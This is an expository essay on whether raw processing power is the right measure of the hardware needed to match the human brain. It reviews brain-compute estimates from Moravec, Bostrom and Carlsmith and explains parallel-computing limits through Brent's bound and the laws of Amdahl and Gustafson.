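# Whether raw processing power is the right metric for the hardware needed to match human intelligence

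## What does processing power measure, and how is a brain converted into it?

Raw processing power is the number of operations a machine can perform per second. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have used it for decades to judge how close computers are to the human brain. They estimate how many operations per second it would take to do what a brain does, then extrapolate from the processing power of current computers to the year in which computers will exceed that estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known forecasts of this kind.

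Forecasters compare brains and computers by total processing power, even though brains have enormous numbers of slow parts and computers have much faster ones. They justify this with the *substitution argument*. If one processing unit delivers fewer useful operations per second than another (if it has lower *core efficiency*), a builder can reach the same total by installing more of the weaker units, so only the total matters. Critics reply that the total leaves out how soon one step can follow another, how much the machine can store, how quickly it can move data, and how well its design suits the program. To settle that dispute, we first need to know what the total counts and how to estimate it for a brain, which is not a device for doing arithmetic.

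### Operations, and the rest of the machine

An operation is whatever step the person counting chooses to treat as basic. Moravec counted instructions, the elementary commands of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He gave speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Most writers now count floating-point operations, or FLOP, and measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Instruction counts and FLOP counts can differ widely, because some instructions involve no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a recent chip can trigger a great many FLOP. Writers on the brain mostly ignore this difference, which is tolerable only because the other uncertainties in their estimates are much larger.

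The abbreviation "FLOPS" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for an amount of computation and others for a rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national computing capacity, distinguishes the amount, a stock, from the rate, a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10^15 FLOP/s) for a day accumulates 86,400 petaFLOP, or nearly 10^20 FLOP. Estimates for the brain are rates, whereas the total computation used to train an AI system is an amount.

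A *core* is a unit that carries out operations one after another, or in small fixed groups, and its *clock* is the regular electrical pulse that paces it. At two gigahertz the clock ticks two billion times a second, so a core that finished one FLOP per tick would perform 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s at that clock speed takes half a million operations per tick. Engineers achieve this by having many cores work on many numbers at once, not by speeding up the clock. The total is the machine's *throughput*, another name for its raw processing power.

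*Latency* is the delay before any one result or piece of data arrives, no matter how many others are on their way. A container ship has high throughput but also high latency, and adding a second ship doesn't make the first one's cargo arrive sooner. *Memory capacity* is how many bytes a machine can hold ready for use. A byte is eight bits, which can represent 256 different values. *Memory bandwidth* is how many bytes per second can move between that memory and the arithmetic units. The *interconnect* is the set of links that carry data between chips or between machines.

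A FLOP/s figure covers only the first of these, throughput. Carlsmith (2020) acknowledges this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He writes that if a machine cannot store the data it needs, or cannot get it to the right place in time, its arithmetic units will be "some combination of useless and inefficiently idle". He still counts FLOP/s, on the idealising assumption that the other resources are in adequate supply.

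### Running a system, training it, and having the program

At best, a FLOP/s figure for the brain gives the hardware needed to *run* a system with human abilities. Training such a system means adjusting its internal settings on examples until it can do the task. This usually takes far more computation than running it once, because training consists largely of running the system repeatedly. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a machine sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s, labeling the picture would take ten microseconds and training the network would take nearly three hours.

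Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning. The makers would then copy the result into any number of cheaper robots. The distinction between training and running also applies to models that copy a particular brain, except that these are fitted to recordings of real neurons instead of trained. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the computation needed for fitting varied too much for a general estimate, so they covered only the computation needed to run the model.

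A computer powerful enough to run a human-level program is of little use without the program, as everyone whose estimate appears below knew. Carlsmith attaches the condition "given the right software, which may be very hard to create" to his main result. Training blurs the line between hardware and software somewhat, since it turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. A forecast that counts the computation needed to train the program, and not just to run it, therefore covers part of the software problem as well.

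### From the retina to the brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most authors round to 10^11. A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects input on branching fibres called dendrites, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, a *spike*, down a longer fibre called the axon. The branches of the axon end at *synapses*, the connections to other neurons. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The expected size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

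That description doesn't include FLOPs, so an estimator has to convert brain activity into them. He can find a part of the brain whose job a computer already does and count the operations the computer uses to do it. Or he can decide how many operations each spike represents and count the spikes.

Moravec took the first course, and he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Anatomists understood it well, and programmers had written robot-vision software that did something similar. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million fibres leave it for the brain, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that it processes about ten such images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

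1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate for the retina holds if the retina only detects edges and movements. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what it would take to replicate the retina in full, and he mentions later neural-network models of retinal cells that imply higher numbers, though he gives them little weight. Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain, which he did by volume, is less certain. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12, a hundredth of his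 estimate. Volume may well be the better guide, since neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to have longer fibres and more connections.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of a thousand neurons at a time. It therefore also depends on somebody writing programs for language and planning that are as efficient as the edge detectors of the 1990s.

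Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checks his figure for the brain's processing power against chess. The special chips of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, calculated moves like a 3 million MIPS machine, which is about 1/30 of that figure. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he counts this agreement as support for the figure. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of 1/3 would have sounded about as plausible.

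### Counting spikes

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gives as 10^17 operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper limit because the brain seems to be highly redundant, and large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. He took Moravec's 10^14 as the low estimate and used the two figures to set a range of dates by which the hardware would exist.

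The factor of five bits is an amount of information, but Bostrom counts each bit as one operation without giving a reason. A single FLOP on 16-bit numbers handles more than five bits at once, so he could just as well have left the factor out.

The assumed rate of 100 signals per second matters more. Carlsmith thinks it is much too high, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which found that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. Replacing Bostrom's 100 with 1 and dropping the five bits reduces the product to 5 × 10^14, within a factor of five of Moravec's number. Some of that agreement is luck, given how much freedom Moravec had in scaling up. But it suggests that most of the thousandfold gap between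 the two estimates came from a guess about firing rates, and that redundancy explains less of it than Bostrom supposed.

Bostrom partly anticipated this. In a note, he considers whether the exact timing of spikes might matter, which would require a finer time step and multiply his estimate by ten. He leaves the estimate unchanged because his other values already seemed too high to him.

### Carlsmith's range

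Carlsmith asked a narrower question than his predecessors. His figures for the brain are budgets, meant to be large enough for a program that performs every cognitive task a human brain can perform, where only the relation of inputs to outputs counts. They are not the number of FLOP/s that "equals" a brain. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. You can work out that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough to do what the steel does, but you have not found the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge *is*. The budget also doesn't measure how much general-purpose calculation a person can do, which Moravec puts at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second.

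Carlsmith used four methods. The mechanistic method, which he relies on most, estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The functional method is Moravec's, applied to the retina and the visual cortex. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Because the brain runs on about 20 watts, this limits how many bits it can erase per second. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that puts the limit at about 2 × 10^22. The fourth method, which he treats only briefly, starts from how much the parts of the brain communicate.

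The mechanistic estimate begins with synapses. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell, which is one addition, or one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike for complications, such as the rise and decay of a spike's effect over some milliseconds, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

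A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The processing power this takes depends on how detailed the model neuron is and how short the time steps are, and Carlsmith's examples span a very wide range.

| Model of a neuron's firing | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model (two equations that reproduce many firing patterns) | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
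| Hodgkin–Huxley model (tracks the flow of ions through the membrane) | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one highly detailed simulated neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary and uses it as his high end, which keeps the total between 10^13 and 10^17. The approach in the bottom row could give a much higher total. It comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, and Carlsmith knew of little other evidence that processes inside dendrites raise the requirement so much. He adds another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which he calls one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. He adds almost nothing for slower signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse between cells, because they are less frequent and less precisely targeted.

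He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are degrees of belief, formed after talking to more than 30 experts, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured those who lean towards low numbers. Showing that a given amount of processing power is enough is also easier than showing that nothing less would do, so even if 10^15 is enough, it may be possible to do the same tasks with much less.

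A sceptic can fairly say that nobody has good grounds for any such number. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce specific behaviours, though they are still some way short of simulating the whole animal. Carlsmith replies that this ignorance widens the range of estimates but is not by itself a reason to expect the true figure to lie near the top.

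### Estimates since 2020

Newer work has not replaced these numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, based on a literature it describes as ranging from 10^15 to 10^17. That lies within Carlsmith's range, and the paper offers the figure as a rough yardstick because how much a brain computes "has no canonical answer". In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considers how many AI systems will have traits, such as agency and intelligence, that make them candidates for moral consideration. Bostrom and Carlsmith had approached that question by counting basic operations, and Shiller points out that this requires some sense of what the different numbers mean.

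*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 86 petaFLOP/s to 1.72 exaFLOP/s, and elsewhere 6.24 exaFLOP/s, so the range is roughly 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The lowest figure corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each updated 1,000 times a second at 1,000 FLOP per update. The paper bases that update rate on the shortest interval a neuron needs between spikes. A thousand to ten thousand FLOP per update is about one for each of a neuron's synapses, so in effect the estimate counts an operation for every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith had considered this way of counting and found that one-millisecond steps lead to 10^17 to 10^18 synapse updates a second. He attributed the unnecessary updates to how engineers build simulations, and saw no reason to think that the brain's tasks require them. No brain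 could sustain 1,000 spikes per second in every neuron, since by Lennie's energy figures an average of 13 would take more energy than the whole body uses.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and, rather than choose a number, repeat a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom. This need not contradict Carlsmith, because the two reports estimate different things. Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain emulation as reproducing the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail, and the computation required rises steeply with finer detail. Carlsmith requires only that the tasks get done. The two reports agree closely on the computation needed to simulate single neurons: Zanichelli and colleagues give up to about 40 FLOP per millisecond for the simplest spiking models, and from a few hundred to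 well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley. But both reports rely on the same 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### One brain and one chip

The objections to the metric are easier to test with a specific brain and machine. The *reference brain* has 10^14 synapses, each of which stores one byte and carries one spike per second, and a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s matches it. These are round numbers for illustration. A real brain may have several times as many synapses and fire them less often. One byte per synapse is Moravec's guess and is probably high, since the estimates Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. The synapses carry 10^14 spikes per second in total, so 10^15 FLOP/s allows ten FLOP per spike, which is the middle of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 on a logarithmic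 scale.

The *reference chip* is the NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs contain many simple arithmetic units, and developers use them to train and run most large AI systems. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the SXM version of the H100 at 16-bit precision, with each number stored in 16 bits. According to the footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that the chip can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the figure is half as large, about 990 teraFLOP/s, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip also has 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and links to other chips that carry 900 GB/s.

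Even with the same biological assumptions, the number of H100 chips needed to match the reference brain depends on numerical precision. On 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs, the H100 reaches at most 67 teraFLOP/s, so matching the brain takes about fifteen chips. On 16-bit numbers, it takes about one. On 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough for synapses, the H100 does about twice as many operations as on 16-bit ones, so half a chip is enough.

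Measured only by FLOP/s at 16 bits, one reference chip equals one reference brain. Across Carlsmith's range, matching a brain takes between a hundredth of a chip and 100 chips. At 10^21 FLOP/s, which he considers unlikely, it takes a million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a cluster of 100,000 H100s, built by the company xAI, whose theoretical peak at 16 bits exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. By this measure, the cluster equals 100,000 reference brains, or a tenth of one brain if a brain requires 10^21 FLOP/s.

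## Can more cores make up for less efficient ones?

The reference chip and the reference brain have almost nothing in common except their total. The chip has a fast clock, while the brain has 10^11 neurons that each need milliseconds to do anything. A forecaster who treats the two as equal relies on the substitution argument, which starts from a product:

R = N × e

A machine's throughput, R, is the number of cores, N, times core efficiency, e, so doubling N offsets halving e. Core efficiency is the clock speed times the operations per tick times the share of ticks on which the core does useful work. A chip with 500 cores, each capable of 1,000 operations per tick at two gigahertz, has an e of 2 × 10^12 and an R of 10^15 if every core is busy on every tick. If the cores are busy only 40% of the time, R falls to 4 × 10^14. A builder who can't keep the cores busier can restore R to 10^15 by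 installing 1,250 cores instead of 500.

A machine with more but weaker cores can have the same total processing power as one with fewer, stronger cores, but for some programs it plainly takes longer. The strongest form of the argument for counting only the total is therefore limited to intelligence. On this view, thinking can be divided into a huge number of pieces that run at the same time, so even very weak cores can all be kept busy. The brain is itself a machine with many weak cores working in parallel, which proves that such a machine can think. Someone forecasting when computers will match the brain could then look at total processing power and ignore how it is divided among cores.

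Bostrom argues along these lines in his 1998 paper. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit around 2007, and looked for reasons to think computers would keep getting more powerful after that. One reason was that brain-like computations are highly parallel, so "a great number of moderately fast processors" would be enough if they were connected, either in one box or over a fast local network. He also proposes restating Moore's law, the observation that chips improve exponentially, in terms of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since power might grow by means other than shrinking transistors. By that measure, a dollar spent on two slow processors counts the same as a dollar spent on one that is twice as fast.

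Making up for less efficient cores with more of them costs money. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations per second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. At that price, reaching Moravec's 10^14 operations per second with more of the same hardware would have cost about $3 billion, and reaching Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 would have cost about $3 trillion. Bostrom accordingly thought that even massive extra funding would do little in the short term, and his forecast depends on cores becoming cheaper as well as more numerous.

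He also describes a more extreme case of substitution, a project of the time that aimed to get 10 trillion operations per second from 100,000 volunteers' home computers through a screen saver. Judged by R, this network would have been nearly seven times as powerful as the best supercomputer in the world. Bostrom says the approach works best on tasks that are very easy to split, such as searching for the key to a code, because the computers can work independently. He suggests that huge brain simulations might run on such a network too, though he leaves the possibility out of his estimates. This seems doubtful, at least at the brain's own speed, because many neurons pass signals to each other within a few milliseconds, while a message across the internet often takes tens of milliseconds. The simulation would probably lag behind a brain even if each home computer did its own share instantly.

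### The hundred-step observation

The case for treating the brain as an existence proof rests on how slow neurons are. In *The Architecture of Mind*, the psychologist David Rumelhart says that neurons operate on a scale of milliseconds and computer components on a scale of nanoseconds, a million times faster. Yet people can recognise what they see, recall a fact or understand a sentence in about a second, which he reasons is only enough time for a hundred or so steps in sequence. Any explanation of these abilities must fit within that limit, and because the tasks are complicated, a great deal must happen at each step.

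Rumelhart takes the term "100-step program" from the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) had called the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" in intelligent activity the most obvious limit that biology sets on theories of the mind. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), who wanted to build parallel machines for AI, reasoned similarly in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*. They concluded that the brain seems to do such jobs through parallelism rather than the raw speed of its elements.

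The figure of a hundred steps is rough. A hundred steps in a second allows about ten milliseconds for each, which is reasonable for a cell that has to collect its inputs before it fires. What counts as a step also matters, since a computer can do a lot in one step if "print this document" counts as one. A neuron's step is considerably bigger than a FLOP, because the cell combines the effects of thousands of synapses at once, up to 100,000 in some parts of the brain according to Rumelhart.

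*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) contrasts its "hundred-step rule" with the AI programs of the day, which needed millions of steps. A program written for a single processor does everything in sequence, whether or not the task requires it, so most of those steps might have been done at the same time on a parallel machine. This weakens the contrast as a criticism of those programs. How much extra cores could help such a program depends on how many of its operations must wait for others, as well as on the total number.

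### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Computer scientists call the total number of operations in a program its *work*, W. Its *depth*, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Suppose a program adds 1,024 numbers. If it keeps a running total, it does 1,023 additions, and each addition after the first needs the previous result, so work and depth are both 1,023. If it instead adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the 512 results in pairs, and so on, it still does 1,023 additions, but in ten rounds, so the depth is ten.

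The same method converts a neural step into arithmetic operations. Bostrom puts the average neuron at 5,000 synapses. A program can add 5,000 inputs in thirteen rounds, and it needs a few more operations to weight the inputs and decide whether the cell fires. Twenty dependent FLOP per neural step is therefore a fair estimate, and probably a generous one, since few of a neuron's inputs are active at any moment. A hundred neural steps would then require a chain of about 2,000 dependent FLOP.

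Now take a machine with p cores, each of which can do s operations per second one after another. Its running time T satisfies

T ≤ W/(ps) + D/s.

Computer scientists usually credit this bound to Brent (1974), who studied how parallel machines could evaluate large arithmetic expressions faster. We can derive it by sorting the operations into D levels, so that each operation depends only on results from earlier levels. If a level contains w operations, p cores can finish it in w/p steps, rounded up to a whole number, which is less than w/p + 1. Over all D levels, the steps add up to less than W/p + D, and each takes 1/s seconds.

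The first term, W/(ps), is the time the machine would take if all its cores were always busy, and it depends only on their total speed. The second term, D/s, is the time for the longest chain, which doesn't depend on the number of cores. No machine can finish in less time than either term, so the true time lies between the larger term and their sum, and the bound is never more than twice the best possible time. The bound assumes that data moves between cores instantly and without adding any work.

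Two imaginary machines with the same throughput show what the second term does. Machine A has 10^6 cores, each doing 10^9 operations per second, which makes it fairly similar to the reference chip if one counts every arithmetic unit as a core. Machine B has 10^12 cores doing 10^3 operations per second each, so its parts run at about the pace of neurons. Both reach 10^15 operations per second. Give each of them a program with 10^15 operations, one second's worth for the reference brain, and vary the depth:

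| Depth of the program | Time on machine A, at most | Time on machine B, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 second | 1.1 seconds |
| 2,000 | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 1,001 seconds |

Substitution works almost perfectly at a depth of 100, but at a depth of a million, machine B needs nearly seventeen minutes to do what machine A does in one second. At that depth, the program has on average only 10^9 operations ready at each level, so 999 out of every 1,000 of machine B's 10^12 cores are idle. Doubling the number of cores would save half a second. Halving the cores' speed while doubling their number would keep R at 10^15 but increase the running time from about 1,000 seconds to about 2,000.

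The middle row shows that the brain's method of using many slow parts doesn't work with just any parts that have the same total processing power. Machine B has the right total, and its cores keep pace with neurons, but it takes two to three seconds to do the 2,000 dependent FLOP allowed for one second of human perception. This is because each core does only one addition per millisecond, whereas a neuron sums its inputs all at once, as currents flowing across its membrane.

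The weak point in R = N × e is that core efficiency, e, depends on the number of cores and the program they run, because both affect the share of ticks on which a core does useful work. By Brent's bound, that share is at least W/(W + pD). For machine B at a depth of a million, this comes to 0.1%, and core efficiency drops from 1,000 useful operations per second to about one. The builder who made up for 40% utilisation by adding cores was relying on the new cores to be busy 40% of the time as well. As a rule of thumb, they will be as long as the number of cores stays well below W/D, the average number of operations that are ready at once.

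Depth depends on the method as well as the task, as the two ways of adding 1,024 numbers show, so a programmer with slow cores can look for a shallower method. Brent did this for arithmetic expressions, but he acknowledged that most expressions in real programs were too small to benefit much. He hoped that compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, might generate larger ones. How much the second term matters in practice depends on how much shallower programs can be made and whether some problems are inherently serial. Amdahl's law is the best-known formula for how much serial work limits the speedup from adding cores.

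### Fast cores can replace slow ones, but not the reverse

Machine A can do whatever machine B does in about the same time, though B can't always match A. Each fast core can replace a million slow ones by doing one operation for each of them in turn, which takes a millisecond. A slow core takes the same millisecond to do one operation, so the fast core can start the next round without falling behind.

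A fast core that imitates many slow ones needs enough memory to store the intermediate results that each slow core would hold for itself. If each slow core holds 1,000 bytes of them, a fast core imitating a million slow cores needs a gigabyte, and it must fetch the right few bytes from that gigabyte a billion times a second. If the memory is too small or too slow, the imitation fails even if the arithmetic is fast enough.

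No number of extra cores would let machine B match machine A on a task where each step depends on the one before. On a chain of a billion such steps, one of machine A's cores takes a second, while machine B takes a million seconds, or more than eleven days, with all but one of its trillion cores idle. Rumelhart makes the same point about brains. He says one could build a serial computer out of units as slow as neurons, but it would exceed the hundred-step limit on all but the simplest tasks. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, applied this argument to the idea that the brain runs something like a standard interpreter, a program that reads stored instructions and carries them out one by one. People react within about 100 neuron switching times, and an interpreter made of neurons would be far too slow for that.

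Bostrom's definition of superintelligence reflects the same limit, though he doesn't put it in these terms. He denies that companies or the scientific community qualify, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A million scientists do more work than one, but they don't answer a question a million times faster.

This asymmetry mostly favors the forecasters, because they want to replace many slow parts with fewer fast ones, which is the direction that works. Carlsmith's example tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour, answering new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours, and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. Even if a reviewer thought without pause for the whole week, at a hundred neural steps per second and twenty dependent FLOP per step, the chain would be about 1.2 billion operations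 long. Machine A's cores would finish it in just over a second, while machine B's would need two weeks. Real chips complete dependent steps much more slowly than their clock speeds suggest, partly because a number fetched from memory can take hundreds of clock ticks to arrive. But even a chip a thousand times slower than machine A on such chains would finish the week's thinking in about twenty minutes, provided it had the throughput for all the other operations.

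So an objection based on serial speed alone does little to undermine Moravec's or Bostrom's estimates. It would be a serious objection to proposals to match a modern chip with a vast number of much slower processors, including some versions of the screen-saver scheme. Serial speed could also matter if the AI programs people write need many more sequential steps than the brain does. The hundred-step observation is evidence that a method with few sequential steps exists for the things people do in a second, but programmers or training may not find it.

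### What Carlsmith assumes

Brent's bound doesn't account for storing and moving data. Neither does Carlsmith, who assumes that a machine has enough of everything else to make full use of its FLOP/s. He does rule out absurd amounts of those other resources, because a machine with unlimited memory could look up answers in a giant ready-made table, and its FLOP/s would then be a poor measure of what it could do.

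Carlsmith concentrated on FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed estimates for the brain in FLOP/s to investigate how much computation it would take to train various AI systems. Keeping to one resource also made a broad investigation manageable, and he regarded the availability of FLOP/s as a key contributor to recent progress in AI. These are good reasons to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, but they do little to show that FLOP/s are the right measure of a machine, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that they do. He says that, as he understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

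He has a better argument for considering FLOP/s separately. Even with memory, communication and everything else in place, the machine has to perform the task's operations in the time available, and extra memory bandwidth can't substitute for those operations. Enough FLOP/s are therefore necessary, though not sufficient, for running a given program on time. One can estimate how many the program needs separately from its other requirements.

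Carlsmith says that even a reader who fully believes his estimates can't conclude directly from them which concrete computers could match human performance, because those computers would have to meet further constraints. His summary nevertheless plots the estimates next to the FLOP/s of existing machines. He mentions the V100, an earlier NVIDIA chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s that cost around $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at a cost of around $1 billion, and observes that such capacities cover the figures he finds most plausible. He warns about memory and bandwidth immediately afterwards, but the chart is easier to remember than the warning. Anyone who moves from "one H100 has as many FLOP/s as the reference brain" to "one H100 could do what a person does" has made the inference that Carlsmith rules out, and the inference would fail even if the right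 software already existed.

His assumption that the machine makes full use of its FLOP/s also assumes that the program has enough to do at every step. A buyer can add memory or better links, at least up to a point, but these won't make dependent steps independent. If the program has too many dependent steps for the speed of the cores, some of the FLOP/s will go unused. The assumption is probably harmless for programs that work roughly as the brain does and run on chips with fast cores.

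### When substitution holds

Suppose the task has a deadline, T. To meet it, a machine must satisfy two inequalities:

ps ≥ W/T and s ≥ D/T.

The inequality for ps sets a minimum total speed, which a builder can reach with fewer fast cores or more slow ones. The inequality for s sets a minimum speed for each core, and no number of cores can make up for falling below it. A machine that comfortably exceeds both minimums will meet the deadline if it can keep its cores supplied with data. For the reference brain in real time, the minimum total is 10^15 FLOP/s, and the minimum speed per core is about 2,000 dependent operations per second, allowing twenty FLOP per neural step. The reference chip's arithmetic units are far faster than that, so between chips of this general kind, one with half the core efficiency and twice the cores is about as good.

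More cores can make up for less efficient ones only if efficiency per core stays the same as cores are added. Each new core needs memory for its share of the task, though Bostrom argues separately that memory is unlikely to be the bottleneck. Its inputs must arrive as fast as it uses them, and it must exchange results with other cores before they need them. It must also perform the program's operations efficiently. The brain meets the communication requirement without connecting every neuron to every other. Feldman's 1984 paper put the number of connections per neuron below the square root of the number of neurons, which is about 300,000 for 10^11 neurons. A machine that imitates a brain could also leave out nearly all the possible links between its units, but signals on the remaining links would still have to arrive within milliseconds.

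## Which work cannot be sped up by adding cores?

Brent's bound includes the time for a computation's longest chain of dependent operations, which adding cores does not reduce. How much this matters to a forecaster who counts only total operations depends on how long these chains are in human tasks and whether a better method could shorten them. Computer designers first used a cruder measure, the share of a program that has to run on one core.

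### Amdahl's law

Take a program that needs one unit of time on a single core. A fraction f of that time goes on work that splits evenly among any number of cores, and the remaining 1 − f goes on work that only one core can do. On N cores, the divisible work takes f/N and the serial work still takes 1 − f. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/N)

As N grows, f/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If 99% of the program is parallel, ten cores run it 9.2 times faster, 100 cores about 50 times and 1,000 cores about 91 times. A million cores run it just under 100 times faster, and no number of cores can reach 100, because the serial hundredth of the original running time always remains. At a million cores, 99.99% of the machine's capacity goes unused. Using even half of it would require a program whose serial part is about a millionth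 of the whole.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, although his paper making the argument has no equations. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs were "housekeeping", the management of data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve it but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third, which limited any parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort to increase parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

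Amdahl's figure of 40% describes the programs of the 1960s, and there is no reason to expect it of a program that thinks. One second of the reference brain's activity takes 10^15 operations, and by the earlier estimate its longest chain is about 2,000 operations long. If we treat that chain as the serial part, it is two trillionths of the work, and many cores could run the whole up to 500 billion times faster than one core. Amdahl's law is therefore no obstacle to matching a brain with a program that works roughly as the brain does, though it could be a serious obstacle for a program that works differently.

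### Gustafson's reply

Twenty years later, John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors, simulating stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The serial share of each program was between 0.4% and 0.8%. For those shares, Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported 1,016 to 1,021.

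He got these figures by giving the larger machine a larger problem. Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of parallel work stays the same as cores are added, which Gustafson said is "virtually never the case" outside academic research. An engineer with a bigger computer simulates the beam on a finer grid and waits about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the grid, while serial tasks such as loading the program take the same time.

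To get his formula, let s′ be the share of the parallel machine's time that goes on serial work. For the rest of the time, 1 − s′, all N processors are busy, and a single processor would need N times as long to do the same work. So:

scaled speed-up = s′ + N(1 − s′) = N + (1 − N)s′

With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 1%, Gustafson's formula, which assumes the problem grows with the number of processors, gives a speedup of 1,014. Amdahl's formula gives 91. Gustafson's figure is partly hypothetical because the single processor's time on the enlarged problem is an extrapolation.

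The Sandia result did not disprove Amdahl's law, though newspapers reported it as a refutation and, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), even the magazine *Science* got caught up in the excitement. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Amdahl measures the serial share on one processor, while Gustafson measures it on the parallel machine. The fluid-flow program spent about 0.8% of its time on serial work when it ran on 1,024 processors. On one processor, the same enlarged problem would take about a thousand times as long, and the serial part would be less than 0.001% of that. With this smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016.

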